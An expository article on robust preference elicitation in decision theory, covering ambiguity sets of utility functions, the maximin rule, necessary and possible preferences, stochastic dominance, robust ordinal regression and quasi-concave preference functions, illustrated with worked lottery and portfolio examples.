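# Robust Preference Elicitation: Choosing Well When Preferences Are Only Partly Known

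## What is the problem, and what does a robust answer look like?

Robust preference elicitation is a family of methods for choosing on behalf of a person or group whose preferences the chooser knows only in part. The chooser asks a limited number of questions, keeps every description of the preferences that fits the answers, and picks the option with the best worst case across those descriptions. The methods come from decision theory and operations research. Typical test problems are choosing an investment portfolio and allocating a security budget.

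Delage (2014), in *Addressing Model Ambiguity in the Expected Utility Framework*, starts with a person who meets a financial adviser to invest some money. A good portfolio is one whose possible gains justify its risks, and how serious a risk is depends on the client, so the adviser asks questions. Suppose the client answers ten like this one, which Delage takes from a 1999 survey by Grable and Lytton: you have just received $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and a coin flip between losing $1,000 and losing nothing. The adviser learns something about the client's attitude to risk from the ten answers, but far too little to rank every portfolio on the market, and must still buy one.

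Asking more questions helps only up to a point. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, point out that questions take the adviser's time and money and tire the client, and that too many can make the answers worse. The adviser should expect to choose while the client's preferences are only partly known.

### The vocabulary

The decision-maker, here the client, is the person or group whose preferences should guide the choice. A prospect is an option together with its outcome in each possible state of the world. An outcome can have several attributes. Wu, Haskell and colleagues (2022), in *Preference robust optimization with quasi-concave choice functions for multi-attribute prospects*, write a prospect with N attributes and T possible states as a list of T × N numbers, where higher is always better. A lottery leaves out the states and gives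 only the outcomes and their probabilities. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, use the example of leaving an umbrella at home. Described as a prospect, this act makes you wet in the rain and leaves your hands free in the sun. If the chance of rain is 0.8, the same act is also a lottery, with a 0.8 chance of "wet" and a 0.2 chance of "free".

A preference function, which the papers often call a "choice function", gives each prospect a number, with higher numbers for preferred prospects. Expected utility is the best-known kind. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, and the value of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that people rank lotteries this way if their preferences meet four conditions: they can order any two lotteries, the order has no cycles,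 it has no sudden jumps, and mixing the same third lottery into any two lotteries never reverses their order.

Each answer the client gives, such as "W is at least as good as Y", becomes an inequality, φ(W) ≥ φ(Y), that the client's preference function φ must satisfy. The adviser then adds general assumptions. The safest is that φ is monotone, meaning that it does not fall when every outcome is replaced by one at least as good. Many models add quasi-concavity (a blend of two prospects is never worth less than the worse of the two) and a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast φ can change as outcomes change. Preferences do not determine the scale of φ, since 2φ + 7 represents them equally well, so the adviser also normalises φ by fixing its value at one or two reference points. Without normalisation, as Delage notes, the worst case over all utility functions is minus infinity, which cannot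 guide the choice of a portfolio.

The ambiguity set, R, contains every preference function that satisfies the comparisons and the assumptions. The worst-case value of a prospect X is the lowest number that any function in R gives it:

ψ(X) = min { φ(X) : φ in R }

(Strictly this is an infimum, since a lowest number need not exist.) If decision x leads to prospect X(x), the robust problem is

maximise over x: min { φ(X(x)) : φ in R }

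This is the maximin rule: choose the option with the highest worst-case value.

Suppose the client maximises expected utility and accepts the sure loss of $500. If outcomes are measured as what remains of the $2,000, this answer implies that u(1,500) is at least ½u(1,000) + ½u(2,000). With utility scaled so that u(1,000) = 0 and u(2,000) = 1, u(1,500) must be at least 0.5 and, by monotonicity, at most 1. The adviser must choose between two lotteries for this client. The first pays $1,500 with probability 0.8 and $1,000 otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.8 × u(1,500), which is between 0.4 and 0.8. The second pays $2,000 with probability 0.45 and $1,000 otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.45 under every utility function consistent with the client's answer. Under the maximin rule, the adviser picks the second lottery because its lowest possible expected utility is 0.45, compared with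 0.4 for the first.

That could easily be the wrong choice for this client. The $1,500 lottery is better whenever u(1,500) exceeds 0.5625, which covers most of the range. Chen and colleagues say the main side effect of the approach is that the worst case can make the decision too conservative when the ambiguity set is large. Their remedy is to shrink the set by asking better questions or making stronger assumptions about the shape of u.

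The same formula also applies to groups. If each function in R belongs to one member of a committee, then ψ(X) is the value of X to the member who likes it least. Wu and colleagues imagine a company that gives its questionnaire to all the senior managers and works with the most cautious estimate of what they want. *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions* (Haskell, Huang and Xu, 2018) uses a version with a benchmark. It replaces φ(X) with φ(X) − φ(Y), where Y is a reference prospect such as the portfolio the client already holds, so the guarantee applies to the improvement over Y.

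### Why not fit one function?

The obvious alternative is to find the single function that best matches the ten answers and optimise it. Delage describes two common ways to do this. The adviser can assume a formula with one or two unknown parameters, such as an exponential or power function, and ask enough questions to estimate them, but this commits the client to the formula's overall shape. Or the adviser can ask for certainty equivalents (the sure amounts that the client finds exactly as good as given lotteries) and join the resulting points with straight lines. This treats the client as indifferent to risk between neighbouring points, and the finished curve does not show how confident anyone should be in it.

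Wu and colleagues give an example in which a fitted formula ranks two mobile phones in the wrong order. A customer compares the phones on nine features, from price and camera to customer service. Each feature has an average level plus a random error, since nobody knows in advance how good the battery or the service will be. The customer weights the features (0.2235 for customer service, 0.0071 for the battery) and adds them up into a score x. The true utility of a score is 2 + 0.1(x − 2) below 2 and 3 − exp(−0.1(x − 2)) above it. The true preference function is the certainty equivalent, which is the sure score that the customer finds as good as the uncertain phone. An analyst who knows none of this fits a power utility, the expected value of x^0.821.

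| | Phone 1 | Phone 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True preference function | 1.980 | 1.970 |
| Fitted power utility | 1.723 | 1.724 |

The rows use different scales, so only the order within each row is meaningful. The customer prefers phone 1, but the fitted function recommends phone 2.

The example is constructed, and the customer loses only 0.010 on a score of about 2. The loss comes from the power formula. The true utility is a straight line below 2 and bends only above it, whereas a power function bends most at low scores, so the fit puts the customer's caution in the wrong place. Wu and colleagues instead read the example as a failure of parametric expected utility when only a quasi-concave function can represent the preferences, which would put the fault in expected utility itself. But their true function only turns expected utility back into a sure score, and because the utility is increasing,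 that never changes the order. This customer therefore ranks phones exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would.

The size of the loss depends on the problem. Delage reports a simulation with real stock returns, in which an investor with a hidden, risk-averse utility function compares pairs of gambles and a program then divides the money among ten assets for the following week. The simulation scores each portfolio by its certainty equivalent under the investor's true utility, in percentage points. Knowing the true function would give 0.12. A fitted exponential utility gave −0.05 after 5 questions, −0.12 after 20 and −0.13 after 80, so more answers did not correct the wrong formula. The straight-line fit gave −0.60 after 5 questions and 0.05 after 80. The worst-case approach gave −0.14 after 5 questions, −0.08 after 20 and 0.06 after 80. It avoided the straight-line fit's large early loss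 and kept improving, though after only 5 questions the exponential formula still did better despite its wrong shape.

### An uncertain world, an uncertain adviser, an undecided client

People easily run together several kinds of not knowing here, and the ambiguity set is meant for only one of them.

The adviser does not know what the market will do next year. Haskell and colleagues call this exogenous uncertainty, and use "endogenous" for uncertainty about the decision-maker's preferences. Distributionally robust optimisation, which Delage traces to Herbert Scarf in 1958, handles exogenous uncertainty by taking the worst case over probability distributions. The problems for the two kinds of uncertainty have the same form, a maximum over decisions of a minimum over a set, but the set contains probability distributions in one and possible preferences in the other. Different evidence narrows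 each set, so market data won't help the adviser learn how much the client minds a loss.

The adviser also does not know the client's preferences, and this is the uncertainty that the ambiguity set describes. Wu and colleagues assume that the client could rank any two prospects, so a true preference function exists in R, but the adviser has too little information to identify it. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, likewise say that information is lacking "particularly from the modeller's perspective". On this view, each new answer can only shrink R, and in principle enough well-chosen answers would reduce it to a single function.

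A client may have no settled preference between two portfolios, however long the interview lasts. Economists call such preferences incomplete. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) separates indecisiveness in beliefs (how likely is a crash?) from indecisiveness in tastes (how bad would a crash be?). A set of utility functions can also represent incomplete preferences. In a model that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok published in 2004, a person prefers one lottery to another when every utility function in a set agrees, and has no preference either way when they disagree. Because the set in that model is the preference itself, further questions would describe it better but would not reduce it to a single function.

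Cailloux and Destercke call this the difference between absence of knowledge and knowledge of absence, and they show that it changes what an adviser can infer. Suppose the adviser learns that the client ranks neither b nor c above a. If the client has a complete ranking without ties, a must be better than both. If the client may be undecided, the adviser can infer only that neither b nor c is better than a.

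Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about treating real preferences as complete. Cailloux and Destercke add experimental evidence, including a study by Amos Tversky and co-authors about a polluted beach. One programme would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean it partially for $250,000. When the researchers asked 104 people to choose directly, 48% took the complete clean-up. They asked a different group of 170 to name the level at which the two programmes would be equally good, and inferred from the answers that 12% preferred the complete clean-up. If people had a firm preference, the form of the question should not matter this much. One could reply that the preference exists and that one of the procedures distorts it, but then one would have to say which procedure does so.

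An undecided client who has to choose will still pick something, and the adviser will record an inequality that doesn't reflect a preference. This is a weakness in Wu and colleagues' assumption, but it doesn't invalidate the method.

Finally, the caution can be the client's own rather than the adviser's. *Maxmin under risk* (Maccheroni, 2002) gives conditions under which a person ranks lotteries by the lowest of many expected utilities. That person has an unclear view of the outcomes and resolves it pessimistically. This ranking is complete because any two worst-case values can be compared. Here the formula describes the person's own preferences, whereas an adviser in preference elicitation uses it because the client's preferences are only partly known, and that client may be quite bold.

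### Where the approach came from

Researchers first worked with sets instead of single estimates when modelling beliefs. *Analysis of Decisions with Incomplete Knowledge of Probabilities* (1965) examines how far bounds and inequalities on probabilities can order a decision-maker's strategies. Twenty years later, Martin Weber did something similar for preferences. His method HOPIE, from *A Method of Multiattribute Decision Making with Incomplete Information*, takes judgements about hypothetical alternatives and extra information such as pairwise comparisons, and returns the set of utility functions consistent with them, which is effectively an ambiguity set. Weber's *Decision making with incomplete information* (1987) became a standard reference for this line of work.

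Moskowitz, Preckel and Yang (1993), in *Decision Analysis with Incomplete Utility and Probability Information*, allow both utilities and probabilities to be only partly known. The decision-maker gives bounds on probabilities, bounds on one certainty equivalent and a series of strict preferences between payoffs, and the questioning continues until the problem is solved. The method relies on the strong assumption that utility is exponential with one unknown parameter. A parallel tradition dealt with options that score differently on several criteria, where the unknowns are mostly the weights. Salo and Hämäläinen (2004) survey this work in *Preference Programming*, and their survey already includes the maximin rule, minimax regret (which limits the loss against the best alternative) and several other rules. They found little guidance in the literature on when to use each rule.

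The modern form comes from Benjamin Armbruster and Erick Delage, who circulated a working draft in 2011 and published *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* in 2015. They replaced the parametric formula with the set of all utility functions that fit the comparisons and have some general trait, such as risk aversion, and showed that a computer can still solve the resulting max-min problem efficiently. Others soon built versions for risk measures, which score a financial position by how dangerous it is.

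This work mainly concerned a single attribute, usually money. In 2018, Haskell and colleagues extended the approach to several attributes and to any monotone, quasi-concave preference function, whether or not it takes the form of an expected utility. They wanted a robust method because, with several attributes, it is often unclear how much a gain on one should count given the levels of the others. Wu and colleagues followed in 2022 with faster algorithms for the same class of functions. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied the approach to cumulative prospect theory, a descriptive model in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and distort probabilities. Here the adviser is unsure of both the value function and the distortions. So far they have tested the method on synthetic answers.

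## What do the answers settle before any decision rule is chosen?

After one answer from the client, the maximin rule picked a lottery that could have been the wrong one. But every utility function that fits that answer ranks some pairs of lotteries the same way, so the adviser can rely on those rankings however bold or cautious the client turns out to be.

The table shows the two lotteries from that example, now labelled A and B, and two more. As before, u(1,000) = 0, u(2,000) = 1, and the client's answer puts u(1,500) between 0.5 and 1. Each lottery pays either the amount shown or $1,000.

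| Lottery | Expected utility | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $1,500 with probability 0.8 | 0.8 × u(1,500) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| B: $2,000 with probability 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C: $2,000 with probability 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D: $1,500 with probability 0.7 | 0.7 × u(1,500) | 0.35 | 0.70 |

*Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) gives the standard definitions, under which one option is necessarily preferred to another if it is at least as good under all compatible functions, and possibly preferred if it is at least as good under at least one. A is necessarily preferred to C because it is at least as good under every function in the ambiguity set. The order of A and B changes at u(1,500) = 0.5625, so each is possibly but not necessarily preferred to the other.

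To test whether X is necessarily preferred to Y, the adviser looks for the function that is least favourable to X in this comparison, and checks whether X still holds up:

min { φ(X) − φ(Y) : φ in R } ≥ 0

The adviser must value both prospects with the same φ, so comparing their ranges is not enough. The ranges of A and D overlap from 0.40 to 0.70, yet A is always better because the difference is 0.1 × u(1,500), which is at least 0.05. For A and B, the adviser runs the test in both directions and gets −0.05 and −0.35. Both are negative, so the pair is unsettled.

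If the client maximises expected utility and there are finitely many outcomes, the unknowns are the utilities of those outcomes. The comparisons and the difference are linear in these unknowns, so the test is a linear program, which computers solve quickly even when it is large. The test presupposes that R is not empty. If no function fits the answers, every preference counts as "necessary" because nothing contradicts it. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, check for this with a second linear program, which finds the largest margin ε by which all the strict preferences can hold at once. The stated preferences are consistent exactly when this ε is positive.

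The client never compared A with C, but their ranking follows from the client's answer that $1,500 for certain is at least as good as an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. If each of these options is offered with probability 0.8, and $1,000 otherwise, the first becomes A and the second becomes C, a 0.4 chance of $2,000 and $1,000 otherwise. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, this mixing preserves the order, so A is at least as good as C. By linear-programming duality, when there are finitely many outcomes, the adviser can derive every necessary preference of an expected-utility maximiser by combining the answers and the general assumptions in this way.

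Necessary preference is transitive. If every function ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then every function ranks X at least as high as Z. It is a preorder rather than a partial order, because two different prospects can tie under every function. Possible preference is not transitive. C is possibly as good as A, because they tie when u(1,500) = 0.5, and A is possibly better than B, but C is never as good as B.

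A new comparison can only shrink R, so the remaining functions still agree on every pair the larger set agreed on, and may agree on more. As the interview goes on, necessary preferences therefore accumulate and possible preferences are eliminated.

### Stochastic dominance: rankings without any questions

Suppose the client has answered nothing, and the adviser assumes only that more money is never worse. R then contains every non-decreasing utility function. X is necessarily preferred to Y exactly when X has first-order stochastic dominance over Y:

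F_X(t) ≤ F_Y(t) for every amount t

Here F_X(t) is the probability that X pays t or less. B dominates C in this sense because it offers the same prize with a higher probability.

The adviser might also assume that the client is risk-averse, which makes the utility function concave: each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. The condition becomes second-order stochastic dominance:

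E[max(t − X, 0)] ≤ E[max(t − Y, 0)] for every amount t

The left side is the average amount by which X falls short of t, counting zero when X is at least t. Liesiö, Kallio and Argyris (2023), in *Incomplete risk-preference information in portfolio decision analysis*, use a simpler version for equally likely states. X dominates Y if, for every k, the sum of the k smallest outcomes of X is at least as large as the sum of the k smallest outcomes of Y.

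Take a lottery G that pays $1,200 or $1,600 with equal probability, and a lottery H that pays $1,000 or $1,700 with equal probability. G has the better low outcome and H has the better high one, so neither first-order dominates the other. A client who needs $1,700 for a deposit and has no use for less should take H. But every risk-averse client finds G at least as good, because the sum of the k lowest outcomes is higher for G at both k = 1 ($1,200 against $1,000) and k = 2 ($2,800 against $2,700).

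Second-order dominance also ranks A above C, because both pay $1,400 on average and C spreads the outcomes further apart. An adviser who had already assumed risk aversion would therefore have learned nothing about these lotteries from the client's answer. The question compared $1,500 for certain with a gamble that pays $1,500 on average. Every risk-averse client finds the sure amount at least as good, so the assumption implies the same inequality as the answer, u(1,500) ≥ 0.5. Asking is still safer, since a client who strictly preferred the gamble would have shown that the assumption was false.

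Stronger assumptions about the shape of utility narrow the set of possible utility functions, which settles more pairs. Third-order dominance, for example, adds the assumption that the decision-maker likes distributions with a long upper tail. Comparisons also narrow these sets, and *Decision Making under Uncertainty when Preference Information is Incomplete* presents its ambiguity sets as extensions of first- and second-order dominance. Dominance can also apply to outcomes other than money. Jansen and colleagues describe a version of first-order dominance for outcomes that the decision-maker can only partly order, in which the utility functions must respect that partial order.

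### Preferences as sets of utility functions

So far the set of functions has described what the adviser doesn't know, but it can also describe a client whose preferences have gaps. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked in 1944 that without completeness, the assumption that a person can compare any two alternatives, one might arrive at a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not develop the idea. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to theirs without that assumption. One of its theorems was false as stated, and Aumann (1964) corrected it by strengthening its conditions.

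Aumann looked for a single utility function that respects the preferences a person does have. If the person strictly prefers p to q, then p gets the higher expected utility, and if the person is indifferent, the two values are equal. But such a function also ranks the pairs on which the person has no view, and nobody can tell from the function which pairs those were.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, keep that information by using a whole set U of utility functions:

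p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

They start from any reflexive and transitive relation over lotteries, complete or not, and assume that the set of prizes is compact, such as the amounts of money between two fixed limits. They prove that such a relation has this form, with U a closed and convex set of continuous functions, exactly when it satisfies independence and continuity. Continuity here means that if a ranking holds all along two convergent sequences of lotteries, it also holds between their limits. An adviser therefore loses nothing by describing a partial ranking with a set of utility functions, provided the ranking meets these two conditions.

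U is not unique. Dubra and colleagues show that two sets represent the same preference exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone, allowing for added constants. So rescaling the functions, adding their averages to the set or adding a constant to any of them changes no ranking. With the client's three outcomes, two functions are enough, one with u(1,500) = 0.5 and one with u(1,500) = 1. Any ranking on which these two agree also holds for every function with a value of u(1,500) in between. Necessary preference therefore does not depend on how the adviser normalises the functions, but worst-case values do.

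### Robust ordinal regression

In 2008, Salvatore Greco, Vincent Mousseau and Roman Słowiński turned necessary and possible preference into a practical method. The family of methods built on the same idea is now called robust ordinal regression. These methods typically help someone choose among options scored on several criteria. The decision-maker compares a few of the options, and the analyst works out what those comparisons imply about the rest.

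An older method, UTA, fits one additive value function to the comparisons. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) identifies its main drawback, which is that the comparisons do not determine that function uniquely. Robust ordinal regression keeps all the functions of the form

U(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

that fit the comparisons, where each uᵢ never falls as its criterion improves. The worst level of each criterion counts as 0, and the best levels add up to 1. The analyst then solves linear programs for every pair of options and reports a necessary and a possible ranking. The two approaches can work together: *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) first fits one function and then uses the two relations to see how far its ranking depends on that particular fit.

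Much of what the method can conclude depends on assuming that the value function is additive. Suppose a customer choosing between two $400 phones prefers the one with the better camera to the one with the better battery. An additive function implies the same choice if both phones cost $800, because price contributes equally to each side. That inference fails if the customer expects more battery life from expensive phones. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) studies the trade-off between allowing such interactions and drawing more conclusions, for choices between sets of items. The analyst lists which combinations of items may have a value of their own. Removing combinations from the list preserves every earlier prediction and may add new ones, as long as some function still fits the answers. The new predictions depend on the removed combinations having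 no value of their own.

The result is hard to show to someone, since nobody can inspect infinitely many value functions. *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding* (2021) gives a procedure for finding a small set of them that reproduces the necessary preferences and the pairs that remain incomparable. This set serves the same purpose for several criteria as the two functions that were enough for the client's three outcomes.

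### Can enough comparisons pin a preference down?

In general, no finite number of answers can identify the client's utility function exactly. The client's u(1,500) could be any number between 0.5 and 1, and ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 cases. It is more useful to ask whether the remaining functions converge to the true one as answers accumulate.

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, prove that the answers identify the preference in the limit under three conditions. First, the space of options must meet a technical condition, which ordinary spaces of lotteries and bundles of goods satisfy. Second, the questions must eventually use options arbitrarily close to every option there is, and cover every pair among the options they use. Third, the class of preferences under consideration must be closed and contain only "locally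 strict" ones, meaning that whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options arbitrarily close to x and y, the first strictly better than the second. This excludes broad regions of indifference. Some such restriction is unavoidable because total indifference is compatible with any answers.

If the client always answers from a true preference in that class, the analyst can pick any preference in the class that fits the first n answers, and these picks will converge to the true one as n grows. So for any two options between which the client has a strict preference, the correct ranking becomes necessary after finitely many answers. Otherwise, the analyst could keep picking preferences that rank the pair wrongly, and those would not converge to the true one. The number of answers needed differs from pair to pair, so some pairs may still be open at any given point. Exact ties may never be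 resolved.

Chambers and colleagues show what goes wrong when the class is not closed. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the client prefers larger numbers. The questions use ever smaller numbers but never 0. After any finite number of questions, the answers also fit a preference in which 0 is as good as 1, and desirability falls steeply to its lowest point just below the smallest number used so far and then rises. More questions move the drop closer to 0 but never remove it. In the limit, 0 is as good as every other option, although the client considers it the worst.

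Assuming that more is strictly better eliminates these functions. Together with a weak form of transitivity, this assumption satisfies the condition on preferences in many ordinary settings, including bundles of goods. Expected-utility preferences over finitely many prizes also satisfy the condition, as long as the person prefers at least one lottery to another.

The theorem assumes only that, at every stage, some preference in the class fits the answers so far. If an undecided client happens to answer consistently, the analyst will therefore arrive at one complete preference, even though the client does not hold it.

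Convergence can also be slow. Chambers and colleagues give an upper bound on how many randomly drawn questions are needed when an expected-utility maximiser sometimes answers wrongly. With three prizes, and a chance of a correct answer that stays above one half by a fixed margin, halving the permitted error in the estimated utilities multiplies the bound by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The number actually needed may be much lower, especially with questions chosen one by one instead of drawn at random.

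Recovering a preference does not automatically recover a utility function either. If u represents the true preference, so do u/2, u/3 and u/4, but this sequence shrinks to zero, which represents total indifference. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) show in *Recovering utility* that this problem does not arise for several standard models when outcomes are amounts of money and the person prefers an act that pays more in every state. Recovering the preference then also recovers the parts of the model, such as the person's beliefs and attitude to risk.

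### What remains open

An adviser with ten answers is far from any limit. Ideally, one option would be necessarily preferred to all the others, but most real problems have no such option. The test for second-order dominance suggests why. With 100 equally likely states, a portfolio dominates its rival only if the sum of its k worst outcomes is at least as large as the rival's for every k from 1 to 100. Usually one portfolio is safer in a crash and the other earns more on average, so neither dominates. For divisible investments, Liesiö and colleagues show that the undominated portfolios are those that maximise a weighted average of these sums for some choice of positive weights.

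The adviser can cut the list further by keeping only options that are best under at least one function in R. An undominated option can fail this test. Suppose lottery E pays $1,500 with probability 0.4, $2,000 with probability 0.21 and $1,000 otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.4 × u(1,500) + 0.21. E beats A by 0.41 to 0.40 when u(1,500) = 0.5, and beats B by 0.61 to 0.45 when u(1,500) = 1, so neither dominates it. But at every value of u(1,500), either A or B is better than E. It is also possible for a dominated option to pass the test. A and C tie for a client who is neutral to risk, so if they were the only options, C would be best under one function even though A dominates it. Liesiö and colleagues therefore remove dominated portfolios first, then use the client's comparisons to find which of the rest could still be best.

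Dominance can settle parts of a decision even when it can't settle the whole. If a company is choosing a portfolio of projects and every undominated portfolio includes a particular project, the company can approve that project without knowing any more about its own attitude to risk. It can drop any project that appears in none of them. Analysts also use dominance as a constraint, requiring the chosen portfolio to be necessarily preferred to a benchmark. Many portfolios may pass that test, and the adviser still has to pick one.

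The same is true of A and B. The client's one answer isn't enough to rank them, so an adviser who can't ask another question needs a rule, such as maximising the lowest possible value or minimising the largest possible regret.

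## How is the worst case found when preferences are only monotone and quasi-concave?

Suppose the adviser adopts the maximin rule but does not want to assume that the client maximises expected utility. If the adviser assumes only that more is better and that φ cannot change too fast, each answer helps with little beyond the two prospects it compared. Haskell and colleagues, and later Wu and colleagues, therefore add quasi-concavity:

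φ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≥ min { φ(X), φ(Y) } for every λ between 0 and 1

The blend λX + (1 − λ)Y averages two prospects outcome by outcome, as when an investor puts half the money into each of two funds. This differs from the mixing in von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, where you get one of two lotteries at random. Suppose one fund pays 1 in a boom and 9 in a slump, and another pays 9 in a boom and 1 in a slump. Putting half the money in each pays 5 either way, but a coin flip between the funds can leave you with 1.

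Wu and colleagues interpret quasi-concavity as a taste for diversification, because it implies that if two prospects are both good enough, so is any blend of them. For any given amount, the prospects worth at least that much form a convex set, which means the set contains the straight line between any two of its members.

When a prospect has several attributes, quasi-concavity means a preference for balance among them, which is easier to dispute. A company that needs either a first-rate engineer or a first-rate negotiator may have little use for someone who is mediocre at both. Its preferences are not quasi-concave, so the method below would give it misleading results.

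### What quasi-concavity permits

Concavity is a stronger assumption than quasi-concavity. If X is worth 0 and Y is worth 10, a concave function must give an even blend of the two at least 5, the average, while a quasi-concave function must only give it at least 0. Concavity also depends on the scale. For positive scores a and b, √(ab) is concave and (ab)² is not, although both rank all pairs the same way. Any increasing change of scale preserves quasi-concavity, so it is a property of the preference itself.

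Expected-utility maximisers have quasi-concave preference functions if their utility functions are concave, but not if they seek risk. Quasi-concavity also allows for many people whom expected utility cannot describe, including those who choose as in Maurice Allais's 1953 example. In the usual dollar version, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. With u(0) = 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second implies the reverse.

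A quasi-concave function can produce both choices. One such function, φ, is the lower of two certainty equivalents, one from the utility function √x and the other from a utility function that rises in proportion to money up to $1 million and a hundredth as fast after that.

| Lottery | Certainty equivalent under √x | Under the other utility | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
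| 10% $5 million, 89% $1 million | $1,240,000 | $994,000 | $994,000 |
| 11% $1 million | $12,100 | $110,000 | $12,100 |
| 10% $5 million | $50,000 | $104,000 | $50,000 |

Each certainty equivalent is quasi-concave because its utility function is concave, and the minimum of two quasi-concave functions is also quasi-concave. Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and co-authors studied preferences of this form in 2015 under the name "cautious expected utility".

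Wu and colleagues mention another way to accommodate Allais's choices, the aspirational measures that David Brown, Enrico De Giorgi and Melvyn Sim introduced in 2012. Each level of satisfaction has its own target and measure of risk, and a prospect is worth the highest level at which the risk of missing the target is acceptable. These measures also allow for people who dislike diversification when their prospects are poor, since someone far short of a target may prefer a long shot. Wu and colleagues show that their worst-case function is an aspirational measure without the region where people dislike diversification, so their model excludes people who take long shots when they are behind.

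### Can anyone tell concave from quasi-concave by the answers?

A finite set of purchases can't show whether a shopper's utility function is concave or only quasi-concave. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if purchases at various prices fit any stable preference for which some slightly different bundle is always better, they also fit a continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function. (The condition excludes total indifference.) Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, trace this result to the finite number of purchases and to the many utility functions that represent the same ranking. Their proof orders the bundles from worst to best and makes each step up in utility enough smaller than the last that no blend of bundles violates concavity.

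A purchase shows that one bundle is at least as good as everything on the affordable side of a straight budget line, whereas an adviser's comparison shows only that one prospect is at least as good as one other. Quah and Tang (2025) prove in *Revealed Convex Preference* that assuming convex preferences, meaning those represented by quasi-concave functions, adds nothing testable if, for each option, the options that the evidence does not place below it form a convex set. Purchases on straight budget lines meet this condition, but a single comparison does not, because it places only one point below the preferred option and the set of all other points is not convex.

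Comparisons can therefore refute quasi-concavity, and Quah and Tang give a complete test. For any finite menu of options, the test builds a set of options that must be at least as good as the menu's worst item if preferences are quasi-concave. The set starts with all blends of the menu. The test then adds anything the client ranks at least as high as an option in the set, and any blend of options in the set, until nothing new appears. If the client strictly prefers every item on the menu to something in this set, no item can be the worst, so no quasi-concave function fits the answers. With finitely many answers, their algorithm needs at most one such check for each option that the client has strictly preferred to something.

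Answers that fit a quasi-concave function can still rule out every concave one, because of ties. Suppose a client is indifferent between the score pairs (1,1) and (2,2) and strictly prefers (3,3) to both. A quasi-concave function can fit these answers by staying flat at first and then rising. A concave function would have to give (2,2) at least the average of the values of (1,1) and (3,3), which is more than the value of (1,1). Richter and Wong (2004), in *Concave utility on finite sets*, show when a ranking of finitely many options has a concave utility function, and construct one if it exists. Kannai (2005), in *Remarks concerning concave utility functions on finite sets*, gives a direct construction.

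In general, a concave function fits a ranking of finitely many options unless some option is a blend of others that are all at least as good, with at least one strictly better. If the ranking has no ties, all the options in such a blend must be strictly better than the blend itself, so no quasi-concave function fits either. So if a client reports only strict preferences, any answers that fit a quasi-concave function also fit a concave one. A client who reports only that one prospect is "at least as good as" another, as in Wu and colleagues' questionnaires, can't refute concavity or quasi-concavity, because total indifference is consistent with every such answer.

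Polisson and Renou point out that expected utility is an exception. The answers limit u much more tightly there, because only its zero point and unit are arbitrary, so nobody can shrink its steps at will. The client could have refuted concavity by strictly preferring the gamble in the adviser's first question.

Outside expected utility, the adviser can seldom tell from the answers which of the two assumptions to make. The choice still matters because it can change the worst case.

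### A small example

In this example, each option is a pair of scores, such as an investment's payoffs in two states or a job applicant's marks on two tests. The adviser fixes the value of (10,10) at 0 and uses a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the largest-coordinate norm, so if neither score changes by more than d, the value changes by at most d.

Before any questions have been answered, the worst-case value of an option is its lower score minus 10. For example, (8,2) is at least as good as (2,2), which is 8 points below (10,10) on both scores and so is worth at least −8. The function "lower score minus 10" satisfies all the assumptions and gives exactly −8, so the bound can't be improved. By the same rule, (3,3) gets −7 and (2,5) gets −8.

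The client then says that (1,9) and (9,1) are each at least as good as (3,3). The table shows the worst-case values with and without assumptions about blends.

| Option | No answers | Two answers, no assumption about blends | Two answers, quasi-concave | Two answers, concave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| (8,2) | −8 | −8 | −7 | −6.5 |
| (2,5) | −8 | −8 | −7.25 | −7.25 |

Without quasi-concavity, the answers don't raise the worst-case value of (8,2) or (2,5). Quasi-concavity raises it for (8,2) by way of (6,2), which is halfway between (3,3) and (9,1). Both of those are worth at least −7, so (6,2) is too, and monotonicity makes (8,2) worth at least as much as (6,2).

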